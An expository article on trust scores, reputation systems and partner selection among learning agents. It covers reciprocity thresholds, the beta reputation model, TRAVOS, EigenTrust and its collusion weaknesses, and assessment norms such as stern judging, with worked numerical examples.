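# Reputation, trust scores and partner selection among learning agents, and their limits under anonymity

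## What trust and reputation do for self-interested learners

Trust and reputation systems record how agents have behaved, and that record affects how other agents treat them later. Seller ratings on eBay are a familiar example. In computer science, an agent is any program that chooses its own actions, such as a trading bot. Like strangers in a market, these programs can often gain by letting each other down. This is harder to prevent when agents learn, because nobody programs their behavior in advance. They find out by trial and error which actions bring reward, and they learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

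Researchers study the problem through social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if all cooperated. Much of the theory comes from evolutionary biologists, who tried to explain how helping between unrelated individuals could survive natural selection. Selection spreads successful strategies through a population, but a learning agent learns only from its own experience, so the biologists' answers need to be checked again for learners.

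### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave each agent 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Any payoffs ranked the same way make a Prisoner's Dilemma, though researchers usually also require two rounds of mutual cooperation to earn each agent more than taking turns exploiting each other (here 6 points against 4).

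The donation game is a special case with only two numbers in it. An agent that cooperates pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. An agent that defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1 the payoffs to one agent are:

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma (Anastassacos and colleagues) | Donation game, b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
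| It cooperates, partner defects | 0 | −1 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the two agents will never have anything to do with each other again. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 4. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. Defection is better by exactly 1 either way, because an agent's own choice settles only whether it pays c, while the partner's choice settles whether it receives b. Both agents can reason like this, and they end with 0 each when they could have had 4. (The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is really a donation game too, with b = 3, c = 1 and one point added to every payoff.)

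### How a learner arrives at defection

Q-learning is a standard method of learning from reward. For every situation s and action a the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to keep testing alternatives.

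An independent learner applies this rule to its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that the rule does not really fit a game, because it estimates the value of an agent's own actions while the payoffs also depend on what the others do. A Q-learner would converge on the best reply to the other agents if their strategies stayed fixed, but convergence is not guaranteed when all of them are learning at once.

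A learner still has an incentive to defect when nothing it does carries over to the next meeting. Suppose it plays the donation game with partners who cooperate with probability p. Cooperating brings 5p − 1 on average and defecting brings 5p. Future rewards are the same either way, so the learner's estimates settle with defection ahead by 1 whatever p is. As more agents discover this, p falls and everyone's reward sinks from about 4 towards 0. The gap stays at 1, so no agent finds a reason in its own experience to return to cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that, at any rate of exploration, mutual defection is the only outcome of the one-shot donation game in which each learner's preferred action is the best reply to the other's. Simulations with random pairing, including those of Anastassacos and colleagues, mostly move towards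 defection too.

Q-learners with no memory of past play are a larger exception than they first appear. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of them, and when the gains from cooperation were large, the pairs cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles. While both cooperate, an occasional experiment with defection yields a high payoff, and eventually both switch to it. Mutual defection then yields low payoffs, so the estimate for defection drops fast. The estimate for cooperation hardly changes because neither agent is trying it. Since that estimate still reflects the earlier payoffs from mutual cooperation, both agents return to cooperating. Geng and colleagues put the limit for this effect at an exploration rate of ε < 1 − √(c/b). For b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.55, far above the rates of 0.05 or 0.1 that are common in simulations. At ε = 0.1, their formula makes cooperation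 the preferred action about 98% of the time, for an idealised pair that starts with identical and optimistic estimates.

This kind of cooperation is a mistake that two learners keep making together, since either would get a higher reward at every step by defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that the cooperation disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates of both actions at the same speed. A designer who wants cooperation to survive better learning has to make it more rewarding than defection.

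### Two conditions for cooperation

One way to make it pay is direct reciprocity: treating an agent according to how it treated you. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derived the condition by comparing two strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Always-defect does what its name suggests. Let w be the chance that the same two agents play another round, so that a pairing lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c each in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) altogether. A defector who meets tit-for-tat takes b once and gets nothing after that. Reciprocating is the better policy among reciprocators when (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than b, which simplifies to

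w > c/b.

Indirect reciprocity means treating an agent according to how it treated others. Let q be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and let cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Among such cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c per meeting. A defector collects b only from partners who have not heard about it, which comes to b(1 − q). Cooperation does better when

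q > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) had already derived this second condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, and stressed that it holds even if no two individuals meet twice.

For b = 5 and c = 1 both thresholds are 0.2. The table gives what an agent earns when its partners all reciprocate, per pairing in the repeated game and per meeting in the reputation game:

| Value of w or q | Repeated game: tit-for-tat / defector | Reputation game: cooperator / defector |
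|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 / 5 | 4 / 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 / 5 | 4 / 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 / 5 | 4 / 4.5 |
| 0 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 |

The repeated game reduces to a single round as w approaches zero, and cooperators help everyone, including defectors, as q approaches zero. The bottom row is therefore the one-off donation game in both columns, where defection yields c more than cooperation.

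Passing the threshold allows cooperation to persist once it is common, but does not get it started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in its first round and never recovers it, so always-defect remains stable however large w is, as Nowak notes.

For learners, the discount factor γ also matters, because the punishment for defecting arrives later. Geng and colleagues found that under indirect reciprocity the condition for cooperation becomes γq > c/b. Defecting on a partner in good standing saves c now but loses b at the next meeting if the next partner knows, and that expected loss is worth γqb today. If c/b is 0.2, an agent with γ = 0.3 in a population where q = 0.5 defects, because γq is only 0.15, even though q alone is above 0.2. In their simulation, 100 agents with γ = 0.999 and q = 0.9 started out defecting and learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. The set-up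 made this easier, because agents were forced to defect on partners in bad standing and only had to learn how to treat those in good standing.

Direct reciprocity changes more when applied to learning agents instead of biological ones. Q-learners do not settle on tit-for-tat, because a patient learner facing it does best to cooperate unconditionally and so drifts away from tit-for-tat itself. Geng and colleagues found that the robust cooperative outcome is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both agents made the same move and defects after they made different ones. This outcome requires γ > c/(b − c), or 0.25 in the example. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) shows that, for some settings, pairs that remember one round and never stop exploring spend most of their time in cooperative strategies, even though always-defect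 is also an equilibrium. Whether agents learn to cooperate in repeated games also depends on the algorithm. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that two learners that each climb the gradient of their own payoff typically end in mutual defection, though a population of them with varied learning rates can escape it.

### Trust scores, reputation and partner selection

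The value of q depends on whether someone observes what an agent did, judges it, and gets the judgement to the next partner in time.

A trust score is one agent's numerical estimate of how another will behave, based on evidence about its past. If B has cooperated with A in nine meetings out of ten, A might give B a score of 0.9. This private score is enough for direct reciprocity, but a third agent, C, can't use it. Indirect reciprocity requires reputation, which is an assessment also available to agents who haven't dealt with B, whether A passes it to C as gossip or a central register publishes it. Usage in the literature varies. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) counts any record of an agent's past behaviour as its reputation, including one based only on the observer's own dealings with that agent.

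Partner selection is any arrangement in which agents choose whom to deal with, or can leave a partner they have. In Nowak's model, agents are paired at random, and those with a bad reputation are refused help by their partners. Where agents can choose, they avoid defectors, who then have nobody to exploit. Biologists also distinguish these two mechanisms. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping, lists indirect reciprocity and reputation-based partner choice as alternative explanations of why a good reputation is beneficial. Partner selection can also work without scores or a reputation system, since an agent can respond to being cheated by leaving that partner.

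### Repeated meetings and lasting identifiers

All of these mechanisms attach an agent's conduct to an identifier, such as a name, an account or a cryptographic key. How well they work depends heavily on how firmly the identifier is tied to the agent.

An agent with a fixed identity has one identifier and cannot drop it or acquire another. Mathematical models of reputation tend to assume this implicitly. In the simulation by Geng and colleagues, each agent carries its good or bad mark from one meeting to the next and cannot get rid of it.

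A pseudonymous agent has a lasting identifier that does not reveal who is behind it. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which Swiss students, in groups of ten, decided whether to give money to one another under pseudonyms. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4, and the donor could see every earlier choice the receiver had made. The students did not need to know each other's identities, because each kept the same pseudonym, and the record attached to it, from round to round. Online, people can often change their pseudonyms at will. Suppose q is 0.9, but a defector takes a new name before its next meeting four times in five, and partners give newcomers the benefit of the doubt, as cooperators do in both reputation models. The chance that the next partner knows the defector's record is then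 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With b = 5 and c = 1, this is below the threshold c/b = 0.2, so defection is again the better choice for a self-interested agent.

An anonymous agent has no identifier that links one encounter to the next, so q is zero and w is effectively zero, even if the same agents meet constantly. Two agents might play a hundred rounds, but if neither can recognise the other, a defection in round ten brings no retaliation aimed at the defector in round eleven. The defection may still make the population as a whole less cooperative, but that is a much weaker and slower deterrent. If no two agents in a population of a thousand ever meet twice, but each has a public record that it cannot shed, q can be close to 1 and cooperation can benefit a self-interested agent.

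Reputation can work even if the same two agents never meet again, but it still needs a lasting identifier that links each agent's encounters to one another. No reputation system can be more reliable than that link.

A fair number of papers call agents anonymous even though their reputation or history is visible. Geng and colleagues write that reputation can sustain cooperation in large anonymous populations, but every agent in their model has a public label of good or bad, so the agents are strangers to one another but at least pseudonymous. The account of the Swiss experiment likewise calls the students anonymized, though their whole giving history was visible. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing the social behaviour of language-model agents, uses the word strictly. In its private condition, the agent learns that its choice is anonymous and will leave no record, while in its public condition,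 future opponents will see the choice reflected in a score. Cooperation among strangers with public labels is not evidence that agents without labels would cooperate.

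## Turning past encounters into a trust score

Assuming for now that agents keep their identifiers, their records stay with them, but partners still have to turn those records into something they can act on. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, traces the idea of trust as a measurable quantity in computer science to Stephen Marsh's 1994 work. Many later methods treat a trust score as the probability that an agent will behave well next time.

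### The beta reputation model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that needs only two counts. If B has treated A well in r encounters and badly in s, A's trust score for B is

T = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that B behaves well with a fixed probability p, which A doesn't know, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first encounter. Bayes' rule then gives each value of p a weight proportional to p^r (1 − p)^s. These weights form a beta distribution, and T is its mean. T is 0.8 after seven good encounters and one bad one, and 0.5 before any encounters.

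The raw share of good encounters would give an agent with one good encounter a score of 1, the same as an agent with a thousand good encounters and no bad ones. The beta score gives them 0.67 and 0.999. It also takes little computation. An encounter that went partly well can add 0.7 to the good count r and 0.3 to the bad count s, and two agents can merge their records by adding their counts, as long as they don't count the same encounter twice.

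### How much evidence is enough

Say a good deal with B gains A 1 and a bad one loses it 4. The expected gain is T − 4(1 − T), or 5T − 4, so A should deal only if T is above 0.8. (For a gain G and a loss L the threshold is L/(G + L).) The table follows a partner that has behaved well every time:

| Good encounters, none bad | Trust score | Standard deviation | Chance that p is above 0.8 | Expected gain from next deal |
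|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 20% | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 36% | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 49% | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 59% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 67% | +0.17 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 96% | +0.67 |

T exceeds 0.8 only when r > 4s + 3. With no bad encounters, three good ones bring A exactly to break-even, so A needs four, and each bad encounter raises that number by four. After a single good encounter the score is 0.67, but with so little evidence p could easily be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.97.

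For one deal, an agent that cares only about its average gain can ignore that spread and look at T alone. The spread matters when A is deciding whether to look for more evidence first. If A wants to be 95% sure that p is above 0.8, it needs 13 good encounters in a row. A stricter rule, which Yu describes, asks for enough encounters to pin down p to within ε with confidence θ, whatever p is:

N = −ln((1 − θ)/2) / (2ε²).

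For ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, this comes to 185 encounters. Yu points out that an agent could face considerable risks while collecting that many.

An agent that follows the 0.8 rule strictly will never deal with a stranger, so it will never collect the four good encounters needed to satisfy the rule. It has to start with smaller stakes, accept some early losses for the sake of later deals, or ask other agents about the stranger.

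The starting score of 0.5 is also the designer's choice. A designer who expects most newcomers to cheat could use (r + 1)/(r + s + 4), which starts at 0.25, and A would then need 12 good encounters instead of four. Newcomers have no record from which the designer could tell which starting score is right. A low score shuts out honest newcomers, but raising it gives cheats a reason to come back under a new name.

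### Agents that change, and agents that planned to

The beta model assumes that p is constant, as ElSalamouny (2009) stresses. If an agent behaves well 100 times and then cheats every time, its score is still 0.802 after 24 bad deals, so a partner using the 0.8 rule will go into a 25th. That deal brings the partner's losses to 100, which cancels the 100 it gained from the good deals.

Some agents plan from the beginning to build up trust and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating one another and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents, also marks trust built up from observed behaviour as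 open to manipulation.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the old counts before each new encounter goes in:

r ← λr + (1 if the encounter was good, otherwise 0)
s ← λs + (1 if it was bad, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9, the trust score of the agent in the example falls below 0.8 after two bad deals instead of 25. The storage company Storj Labs (2022) has used this update to rate the computers in its network.

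Forgetting limits how much evidence a record can hold. The counts can't add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 encounters' worth at λ = 0.9 and only 2 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, even a flawless partner never scores above 0.75, so an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would trust nobody. That agent needs λ above 2/3 to trust anyone. Even at λ = 0.9, it will often reject honest partners that are well worth dealing with. A partner that fails by accident one time in ten brings an average gain of 0.5 per deal, but its score hovers around 0.83, and a single failure will often push it below the threshold.

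Many learning systems use an exponential moving average instead:

T ← λT + (1 − λ)x,

where x is 1 after a good encounter and 0 after a bad one. This is the Q-learning update with future reward left out and 1 − λ as the learning rate. It stores one number and reacts about as fast: with λ = 0.9, a perfect score drops below 0.8 after three bad encounters. But it keeps no count of the evidence, so a T of 0.8 may rest on two encounters or two hundred.

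Choosing the forgetting factor λ is mostly guesswork. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) set it from the data. Their agent checks how well a partner's older record predicts its latest behaviour, and forgets faster when the prediction is poor. On the ratings of five Amazon sellers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed factor. This is hardly more accurate, but the fixed factor reached 0.35 only because they had tried the whole range and picked the best.

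Another simulation included a scam artist who behaves well for half the run and badly for the rest. Heavy forgetting predicted this agent's behavior best, but it left so little evidence that the predictions had low certainty.

A forgetting factor can't prevent the first betrayal, and someone selling a fake painting needs only one. Weighting encounters by what was at stake helps more, and Jøsang and Ismail's system allows this. If a small sale counts as 0.01 of an encounter, a hundred of them add up to r = 1 and a score of 0.67, which is too low for a buyer who requires 0.8 before a large purchase. The fraudster then has to build its record with expensive honest deals.

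### Reports from other agents

An agent A with no experience of agent B can ask agents that have some. If they all tell the truth and B treats everyone alike, A can add their counts to its own as if those encounters had been its own. Yu cites experiments in which reports gave an accurate picture sooner, but an agent's own experience was more useful in the long run. Those experiments left out biased reports, which are the main difficulty. A dishonest reporter can also invent large numbers, and a claim of 5,000 good encounters will outweigh all other evidence.

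A simple defence is to throw out reports that are far from the majority. This works only while most reporters are honest. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, describe a case where it would fail. If nobody has dealt with B yet, the only agents offering an opinion are those with a reason to lie.

TRAVOS, their system, judges each reporter by its own past accuracy instead. It works like this:

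1. A computes a beta score from its own encounters, and a confidence, which is the share of the beta distribution lying within a chosen margin of the score. It asks for reports only if the confidence is too low.
2. For each report, A works out the score that the reported counts imply and sees which of five bins it falls into: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.
3. A looks up the earlier occasions when the same reporter gave it a score in that bin, and counts how the deals that followed turned out. These counts give a new beta distribution. The share of it that lies inside the bin is ρ, the estimated chance that the report is accurate.
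4. A pulls the report towards total ignorance. If the reported distribution has mean E and standard deviation σ, A replaces them with 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5) and 0.29 + ρ(σ − 0.29), where 0.5 and 0.29 belong to the flat distribution.
5. A converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own.

Suppose a reporter tells A that B behaved well in eight encounters out of eight, which implies a score of 0.9. What A makes of this depends on how similar reports from the same source turned out:

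| After earlier reports between 0.8 and 1 | ρ | The eight encounters count as | Score from this report alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deals, all good | 0.91 | 6.9 good, 0.2 bad | 0.87 |
| No deals yet | 0.20 | 0.7 good, 0.2 bad | 0.58 |
| Ten deals, five good | 0.01 | almost nothing | 0.50 |

Only the report in the top row would lead A to deal. Step 4 also limits the effect of the invented 5,000, because it shrinks large counts the most unless ρ is very close to 1.

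Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers with 20 reporters, and compared it with a version of the beta system that discards outlying reports. When half the reporters lied as badly as they could, both systems still did better than assuming 0.5 for everyone, and TRAVOS improved as it learned who was lying. When all the reporters lied, both did worse than that assumption, though TRAVOS did less badly. TRAVOS also needs enough past encounters with each reporter. With half the reporters lying and only ten encounters with each, agents that combined reports with their own experience did worse for a while than agents that ignored reports. This effect disappeared at 20 encounters.

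Wang and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of bins, and that the accuracy measure becomes oversensitive when the counts are large. In their method A compares the report with what it later finds out for itself. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the reported beta distribution, and α the share of good encounters that A went on to have. The report's accuracy is

q = 1 − √((α − m)² + v).

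A then adds q of a good encounter and 1 − q of a bad one to the reporter's record, scaling both down when either the report or A's own experience rests on little evidence. If a reporter claims 19 good encounters and 6 bad (0.76 good), and A then has 800 good out of 1,000 (0.80), q is 0.90. An earlier method by the same researchers would have counted this report as bad because 0.76 isn't exactly 0.80.

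A reporter can also build a good record and then exploit it. Wang and colleagues simulated an agent, A, with a provider that behaved well 90% of the time and two reporters, one of which turned dishonest at step 50. A's estimate of the provider fell from 0.90 to about 0.71 and returned to 0.88 about five steps later, while its trust in the dishonest reporter dropped from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten steps. The quick recovery depends on A dealing with the provider directly and seeing how it behaves, so an agent that relies on a report for a single important decision has no chance to correct its estimate this way.

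### EigenTrust

The methods so far give each agent its own opinion of B. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead compute a single score per agent for the whole network. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where some users hand out fake files. An agent scores highly if other high-scoring agents have had good experiences with it.

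Each agent i takes its good encounters with j minus its bad ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by its total over all agents. The resulting share, c_ij, is how much of its trust i gives to j. Since the shares add up to 1, nobody gains influence by reporting huge numbers. The global scores t then satisfy

t_j = Σ c_ij t_i, summed over all agents i.

Take three agents. A has a balance of +4 with B and +1 with C, so it gives them 0.8 and 0.2 of its trust. B has +3 with A and −2 with C, so A gets everything. C has +2 with each of the others and gives them 0.5 each. This makes

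t_A = t_B + 0.5 t_C
t_B = 0.8 t_A + 0.5 t_C
t_C = 0.2 t_A

Starting from equal scores and applying the three equations again and again gives:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.093 |
| Limit | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

The limit is the principal left eigenvector of the matrix of shares, which gives the method its name. Each agent's entry is also the fraction of time that a visitor would spend at that agent if it kept moving from agent i to agent j with probability c_ij.

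That picture shows how to cheat. Suppose C finds an accomplice, D, and they give all their trust to each other. A visitor that wanders from A to C can never get out again, so in the limit C and D hold all the trust in the network. Kamvar and colleagues therefore send the visitor back to a few pre-trusted agents with some probability a at every step:

t_j = (1 − a) Σ c_ij t_i + a p_j,

where p_j is an equal share for each pre-trusted agent and zero for the rest. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and a = 0.1, C and D still hold 51% between them. With a = 0.5 they hold 12.5%, but then A's own opinion dominates the result. Everything depends on choosing pre-trusted agents that deserve it.

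In simulations of EigenTrust by Kamvar and colleagues, colluding agents that always sent fake files did badly because honest agents gave them no trust to pass among themselves. With 40% of the network malicious and honest agents sending fake files by mistake 5% of the time, about 87% of downloads were fake when agents picked sources at random and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Malicious agents did better by sending real files half the time, which raised the share of fake downloads to 28%.

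In the most efficient attack, some agents sent only real files, earned high scores, and passed their trust to accomplices that sent only fakes. About 400 real files were enough to get 5,000 fake ones downloaded, whereas agents that sent both kinds themselves needed more than 1,000 real files. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust resists three natural attacks but performs poorly when two kinds of malicious agent cooperate. The attack works because EigenTrust relies on the assumption that agents sharing real files also give honest ratings. TRAVOS avoids that assumption by scoring the accuracy of an agent's reports separately from its conduct.

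EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero. Agents with bad records also end up with zero, so a cheat gains nothing by posing as new, but the score doesn't distinguish honest newcomers from cheats. To let newcomers prove themselves, Kamvar and colleagues have agents choose a zero-score source 10% of the time, but one actor with thousands of names can take over that pool. Always choosing the top scorer would be even worse. In their simulation, this put one agent on course to serve nearly every request it could answer.

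EigenTrust's scores are also only relative. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average in a network of a thousand agents is 0.001 whether or not most of them are honest. An agent therefore can't use EigenTrust to check whether its partner meets an absolute threshold such as 0.8. Kamvar and colleagues concede that it offers no protection against an agent that sends a virus with every hundredth file, since 99 good encounters outweigh one bad one however much damage it does.

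### What the methods take for granted

According to Yu, researchers on trust between agents generally assume that all agents are self-interested and that those looking for a partner always prefer the most trustworthy one. They also assume that every rated agent has an identity, which it may discard. Jøsang and Ismail go further and assume that no agent can change its identity.

Models also commonly assume, mainly for simplicity, that encounters are either good or bad, that the agent finds out which straight away, that most reports are reliable, and that a popular agent can serve any number of partners without its quality slipping. Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions, as TRAVOS does for reliable reports, but usually one at a time. The evidence also comes mostly from simulations, where the researchers decide how the cheats behave. Yu found that over 80% of 71 papers on trust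 at three leading AI conferences between 2002 and 2012 tested their models this way.

Two recent papers question whether one score on one platform suits today's networks of AI agents. According to *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), the classic models assume that everyone can read the trust data within a single system, and none offers a standard way for one company's software to query another's. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends testing such networks for five kinds of trust and reporting each result separately. The tests include whether agents stay within their authority and whether their information is sound. A single score could hide which kind of trust had failed.

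Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards or penalties its score brings. For learning agents, this is the most doubtful assumption. The method is meant to tell good agents from bad ones, and they leave aside whether scoring makes agents behave better. A Q-learner's behaviour does depend on its rewards. Once partners start refusing agents with scores below 0.8, its p is no longer fixed, because the learner may find that it earns more reward by behaving well, or even more by behaving well four times and then cheating.

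## Deciding which actions earn a good reputation

Trust scores are based on counts of good and bad encounters, but it isn't always obvious how to classify an encounter. Suppose A refuses to help B because B cheated somebody else. A has defected, but refusals like this remove the advantage of cheating. The assessment rule determines whether an observed action like A's raises or lowers an agent's reputation.

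Most research on these rules uses a simple setting in which agents play the donation game with random partners and everyone can see whether an agent's reputation is good or bad. After each encounter, an observer applies the rule and gives the agent a new reputation.

### Four assessment rules

A rule that can tell A's refusal from ordinary cheating has to look at the partner's reputation as well as the agent's action. That makes four cases, each with two possible verdicts, so there are 16 such rules. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes the four most common in research. They agree about good partners and differ only about bad ones:

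| What the agent does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

Image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, ignores the partner's reputation. If A refuses to help B, a cheat with a bad reputation, A loses its own good reputation. If A next meets C, who helps only partners with good reputations, C refuses A and loses its good reputation too. One cheat can this way start a chain of bad reputations among agents that never cheated anyone. Under simple standing or stern judging, A keeps its good reputation after refusing B, so C helps it. These two rules differ only if A helps B. A then keeps its good reputation under simple standing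 but loses it under stern judging.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out how much a good name is worth. If everyone else helps only good partners, it is worth exactly b under all four rules, because it brings one extra donation on average before the next verdict replaces it. With b = 5 and c = 1, and leaving out mistakes and discounting, the agent's choices are worth:

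| Choice | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help / refuse a good partner | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Help / refuse a bad partner | 4 / 0 | 4 / 5 | −1 / 5 | −1 / 0 |

Under image scoring, a self-interested agent does best to help everyone, cheats included, because refusing a cheat saves it 1 but loses it 5. Once enough agents learn this, nobody punishes cheats any more. The condition γq > c/b, which Geng and colleagues derived for this rule, has the same flaw. When it holds, helping is worthwhile whether the partner is good or bad, so it mattered that their agents had to refuse bad partners.

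Under shunning, an agent gets a bad reputation just for meeting a bad partner, even if it makes the better choice and refuses to help, so bad reputations spread. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) found in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* that most agents ended up with a bad reputation under shunning even when all were willing to help good partners.

Simple standing and stern judging avoid both problems. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that they also tolerate exactly the same amount of error. Let μ be the chance that the observer records the wrong reputation, e the chance that an agent fails to give help it meant to give, and d the chance that a defection looks like cooperation. Under either rule, helping only good partners is stable if

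b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

With all three error rates at 10%, b/c has to be above about 1.54. The rules share this threshold because it depends on the payoffs from helping or refusing a good partner, which are the same under each rule. They differ in the loss from helping a bad partner, which is 1 under simple standing and 6 under stern judging. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that such larger losses explain why stern judging does better in evolutionary simulations.

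Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the rule in *Stern-Judging* after it emerged from a simulation of natural selection and mutation. They attribute its success to its being unambiguous, punishing relentlessly but forgiving quickly. Santos and colleagues found that it produced more cooperation in small populations than any other rule of this type. Simple standing did worse because agents that help everybody keep their good reputations and can spread, and defectors then exploit them.

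According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, most researchers rank stern judging first and simple standing close behind, while image scoring and shunning generally can't keep cooperation above 50%. The same paper reports that the choice of rule matters less when an institution with several members does the judging. An institution of the right size and strictness could match or beat the usual results for stern judging, whichever of the rules it used.

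### The leading eight

A rule can also take the agent's own current reputation into account. This gives eight cases instead of four, and 256 possible rules. After searching through all of them, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, described the eight that keep cooperation high and stable even when agents fail to help as intended and observers report wrongly. These rules agree on the following:

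| Agent and partner | If the agent helps | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good agent, good partner | good | bad |
| Good agent, bad partner | either | good |
| Bad agent, good partner | good | bad |
| Bad agent, bad partner | either | either |

Three entries are free, meaning each can be either good or bad, which gives eight rules. Each rule is paired with a strategy of helping good partners and, while in good standing, refusing to help bad ones. What a bad agent should do with a bad partner depends on the free entries. An agent that has lost its good reputation can regain it by helping a single good partner. Ohtsuki and Iwasa sum up the keys to success as being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving.

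Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight norms that ignore the agent's own reputation. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because under both, a good agent loses its good reputation for refusing a bad partner.

Like tit-for-tat, these rules can sustain cooperation once it is common, but they don't start it. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that always defecting is also stable under any rule. If nobody helps anybody, an agent that gives up 1 unit of payoff to earn a good reputation gets nothing in return.

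### Q-learners under stern judging

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to test whether independent learners would use such a rule. They gave 10 Q-learners public reputations and had a central authority apply stern judging after every encounter. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. The learners had a discount factor of 0.99 and explored 10% of the time. The authority made a mistake about one time in a thousand.

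Evolutionary models predicted 70 to 75% cooperation for a population of this size when the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up (b/c = 5). The Q-learners mostly defected. At b/c = 5, they cooperated hardly more than under a useless rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even at b/c = 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues used a discount factor easily high enough for cooperation to be stable, but defection was stable too, and learning usually led to it. They attribute this partly to a common weakness of independent learners, which don't allow for changes in the other agents, and partly to early behaviour so erratic that reputations carried little information.

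Stern judging also makes reputations a poor guide to willingness to help when agents always defect. Each agent gets a good reputation after refusing to help a bad partner and a bad one after refusing to help a good partner, so about half of them have good reputations at any moment.

A Q-learner also receives "good" and "bad" only as a 1 or a 0, so the words have no meaning for it. Stern judging works just as well with the labels swapped. If everyone helps only bad partners, an agent that helps one is labelled bad and so receives help in turn. In the model by Santos and colleagues, populations under stern judging spent about half their time in each arrangement and cooperated in both. Agents in that model copy successful neighbours, so the whole population tends to end up with the same reading of the labels. Q-learners don't copy anyone, so they can end up divided over which label should bring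 help.

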